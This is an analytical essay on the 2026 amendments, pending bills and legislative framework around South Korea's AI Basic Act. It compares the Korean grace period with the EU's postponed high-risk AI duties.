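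Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described growing support for starting a public debate on further amendments as soon as enforcement began. The reason was that lawmakers had written the Act before they fully understood how fast AI would develop or how each industry would use it. Mok has a similar worry but concludes that the country should have been slower to legislate.

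The ministry planned a task force to review the Act and its guidelines continuously from February 2026. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* describes what seems to be the same review, a formal forum where industry, academics and civil society discuss possible refinements. It isn't known which changes, if any, came from civil society groups.

The rest of the December amendment took effect on 21 July. Public bodies must now consider AI products and services first when they buy, and the state must support people who have difficulty using AI, as Edaily reported. The ministry published a draft of the accompanying decree on 21 May, so that part of the revision took two months.

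In the July amendment, "AI-vulnerable groups" means people with poor access to AI, though the term could suggest people who need protection from harmful AI. The draft decree extended it to job seekers, women returning to work after a career break, farmers and fishers, and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region, because they may be unable to afford the most capable services. Policymakers must let such groups take part in policy decisions. A job seeker can now benefit from a programme that offers better AI tools, but gains no new right when an employer's AI rejects their application.

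### The bills of summer 2026

Lawmakers were more active than the ministry. They introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안. In early August, seven were before the science committee and two were still open for public comment.

The bills would change the law in different directions. Some concern labels, AI agents, dangerous models and the management of workers. Among the others:

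- Lee Hun-gi's bill would state that companies may use data for training AI if the data is not personal.
- Chae Hyun-il's bill would require public agencies to pass a security review before they use AI, control who has access to it, and prevent leaks of public data.
- Another bill would add children and teenagers to the AI-vulnerable groups, so that the state would have to plan for their protection.

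The last of these would give the term "vulnerable" some of the protective meaning that it lacks now.

Ahn Cheol-soo's bill of 26 July would divide responsibility for labelling between model developers and service companies. 조 reported that it was still in committee in late September. No labelling bill was publicly known to have passed by early December.

Pending bills can also make it harder for companies to decide how to comply. Suppose a startup that makes plainly artificial pictures chose an invisible mark in January and paid to add it to every file. If Ahn's bill passed, the startup would have to switch to a label that people can recognise. A startup that expected this might wait for the Assembly to vote before building anything.

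Bang Jung-mi, a law professor at Myongji University and a member of a ministry group on AI legislation, made a similar objection in a column for ZDNet Korea in August. About 20 amendments were pending by then, although the Act was less than a year old and parts of its regulation were still on hold. Bang thought it hasty to amend the law before anyone could judge whether it worked, and feared that the bills would add to uncertainty. Bang wants South Korea to rely more on existing laws and self-regulation, as Japan and Singapore do.

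This objection is convincing for new duties whose effects nobody has studied, but weaker for plain defects in the wording. Lawmakers don't need years of experience to decide whether a bank that screens loans with its own AI is an AI business operator, and leaving that question open also creates uncertainty.

### The framework of 6 November

On 6 November 2026, the presidential AI council adopted a framework for all AI legislation to try to bring order to the lawmaking. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the current Assembly had received 477 bills mentioning AI in the roughly 29 months since it opened in mid-2024. The previous Assembly had received 170 in four years.

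| Assembly | Bills that mention AI | Months | Bills per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous, 2020–2024 | 170 | 48 | 3.5 |
| Current, to 19 October 2026 | 477 | about 29 | 16.4 |

The monthly rate is about 4.6 times as high as before. The council says 4.7 times, probably because it did not round the period up to 29 months.

These numbers overstate how much regulation is coming. They include every bill that mentions AI, even those that fund it or refer to it only briefly, and many bills never become law. They are better evidence that dozens of laws could soon contain their own definitions of the same things. According to the Seoul Shinmun, the framework's purpose is to prevent such overlaps and conflicts.

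Under the framework, ministries are to amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or the rules made under it, before proposing a new one. The main exception is defence and national security, where the council prefers a separate law because the Act does not cover them. The council also allowed for separate laws where speed matters for industry, for example on AI data centres.

The council wants to clarify companies' existing duties rather than add new ones. But it promises quick legislation when misuse of AI poses a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it.

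Clarifying a duty is hard to distinguish from adding one in the cases that matter most. If the Assembly declared that a bank's own loan-screening AI falls under the Act, applicants would consider this a clarification, but a bank that had relied on the narrow reading would consider it a new duty. Declaring the opposite would make the law equally clear but protect fewer people. The Federation of Korean Industries wants lighter treatment of in-house AI, so both sides can cite the framework in their favour.

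The framework is clearer about hospitals and employers. Giving them duties towards patients and job applicants would plainly add to the law, and supporters would have to show that the danger is real and that other laws are insufficient. That is difficult when few people know that AI was used in a decision about them.

The council also has limited power over the many bills being introduced. It will help ministries apply the framework and check whether they do, but Assembly members can introduce any bill they like, as they did nine times over the summer.

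박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, also reports that the council set up seven task forces at the same meeting. They cover young people, superintelligence, international cooperation, cyber resilience, culture, training data, and a Korean supply chain of chips, models and services. None is specifically about the disputed parts of the Act.

Ten days later, on 16 November, the government said it would supplement the Act to support innovation by companies, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. The headline mentions companies but not the people affected by AI, though a headline alone is weak evidence of the whole policy. The headline fits the framework's preference for clearer duties over additional ones.

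### What a year without penalties can teach

Correcting a law depends on learning how it works. No investigation, corrective order or fine under the Act had become public by early December 2026. That could mean companies are following the rules, or many are ignoring them and nobody is checking.

A single published investigation would be informative because the ministry would have to determine whether a real system had a "serious effect" and how much its human reviewers actually decided. The company could challenge those findings in court. Enforcement would also show whether companies obey an order when the fine for ignoring it is small.

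Enquiries to the support desk show which rules companies find confusing, and officials can use them to improve the guidelines. But the enquiries don't show how many apps leave out their labels, or whether a label changes what viewers believe.

The information also comes mainly from companies. A rejected loan applicant has no comparable desk and may not know that AI played a part. Kang Ji-won stressed at the November seminar that applicants can dispute a result or ask for compensation only if they know the lender used AI. Civil society groups can bring some of these cases to the review forum, but they also have to find out about them first.

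The grace period reduces both the harm from a bad rule and the benefit from a good one, so it does not by itself make regulating early the better choice. Careful companies do the paperwork during the grace period anyway, so they bear most of the expense if the rule is bad. Careless companies do nothing, which lets them charge less than careful ones but leaves their customers and the people they make decisions about without the protection a good rule would give.

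The ministry could give the task force better evidence before fines begin. It could check a sample of popular Korean and foreign apps for labels and publish the results, or publish its rulings on high-impact AI without naming the companies.

### The European alternative

The EU postponed some duties rather than postponing the penalties for all of them. 정 and 이 point out that it delayed its rules for most high-risk systems but let its transparency rules begin on schedule.

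Europe's postponed rules take effect on a definite date, and no company can break them before then. A Korean company with a high-impact system but no risk plan is already breaking the law, and it doesn't know when the ministry will start enforcing it.

Postponing the rules saves companies money. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, cites an estimate that keeping one system in line with the European rules costs 29,300 euros a year. A company that puts off all of this work for the 16 months of the delay would save about 39,000 euros per system.

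The Korean duties probably cost less, since they don't require a conformity assessment. But if a Korean company spent even two thirds of the European figure, it would spend about 19,500 euros a year, more than the maximum Korean fine of roughly 17,000 euros. So even after the grace period ends, fines alone may not make compliance worthwhile.

Europe's delay means that nobody gains experience with the postponed duties. South Korea has at least learned that companies struggle with the term "serious effect" and with human involvement, and it can revise its guidelines before Europe's rules begin. Europe has the advantage on labels. Its labeling duties started later than South Korea's, but it made no general promise to hold back enforcement, so it may be the first to learn how companies respond.

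### Which disputes the revisions have reached

The quickest way to correct the Act is through guidelines, which the ministry can rewrite alone. Changes to the decree need the Cabinet, and changes to the statute need the Assembly. These three routes differ considerably in which problems they can fix.

| Disputed point | Where the change would have to come | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
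| How serious an effect must be, and how much human review counts | Guidelines, or a binding definition in the decree or statute | Ministry revising the guidelines |
| Whether a bank's own AI is covered | Statute | Unsettled |
| Labels for minor edits, and who must add them | Statute | Bills introduced, none known to have passed |
| AI that manages workers | Decree or statute | Bill introduced |
| Computing threshold for the most powerful models | Decree | Unchanged |
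| Duties of hospitals and employers to patients and applicants | Statute | Unchanged |
| Public purchasing and access to AI | Statute and decree | Changed on 21 July 2026 |

So far the completed changes to the statute have mostly concerned promotion, access and the organisation of the council, partly because few people oppose them. Changing the definition of high-impact AI takes longer because any change leaves some people worse off. But slow lawmaking is not the only reason for the delay, since the government can add fields to the high-impact list by decree. It could cover software that manages workers without waiting for Jeon Jong-deok's bill. In July it showed that it can put a decree into effect two months after publishing the draft.

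The government has been trying to clarify the criteria for high-impact AI since at least November 2025, when it made this part of its plan for easing AI regulation. The January 2026 guidelines included criteria, which then became the second most common subject of enquiries, and in September officials began working on them again. 조 reports that some people want a more basic correction, a clearer definition of an AI system.

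The Stimson Center paper suggests setting criteria for each type of use, together with the ministries and organisations that know each field. An AI system at a news agency may spread false information, while one that controls traffic lights may cause a crash, so a single test of seriousness fits neither well. Separate criteria would be easier to apply, but the science ministry would have to share decisions with other ministries.

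From better guidelines, a startup could learn, for instance, that its loan score is high-impact if bank staff follow it in nearly every case. But the Assembly would have to change the law to make the bank explain a refusal to the applicant.
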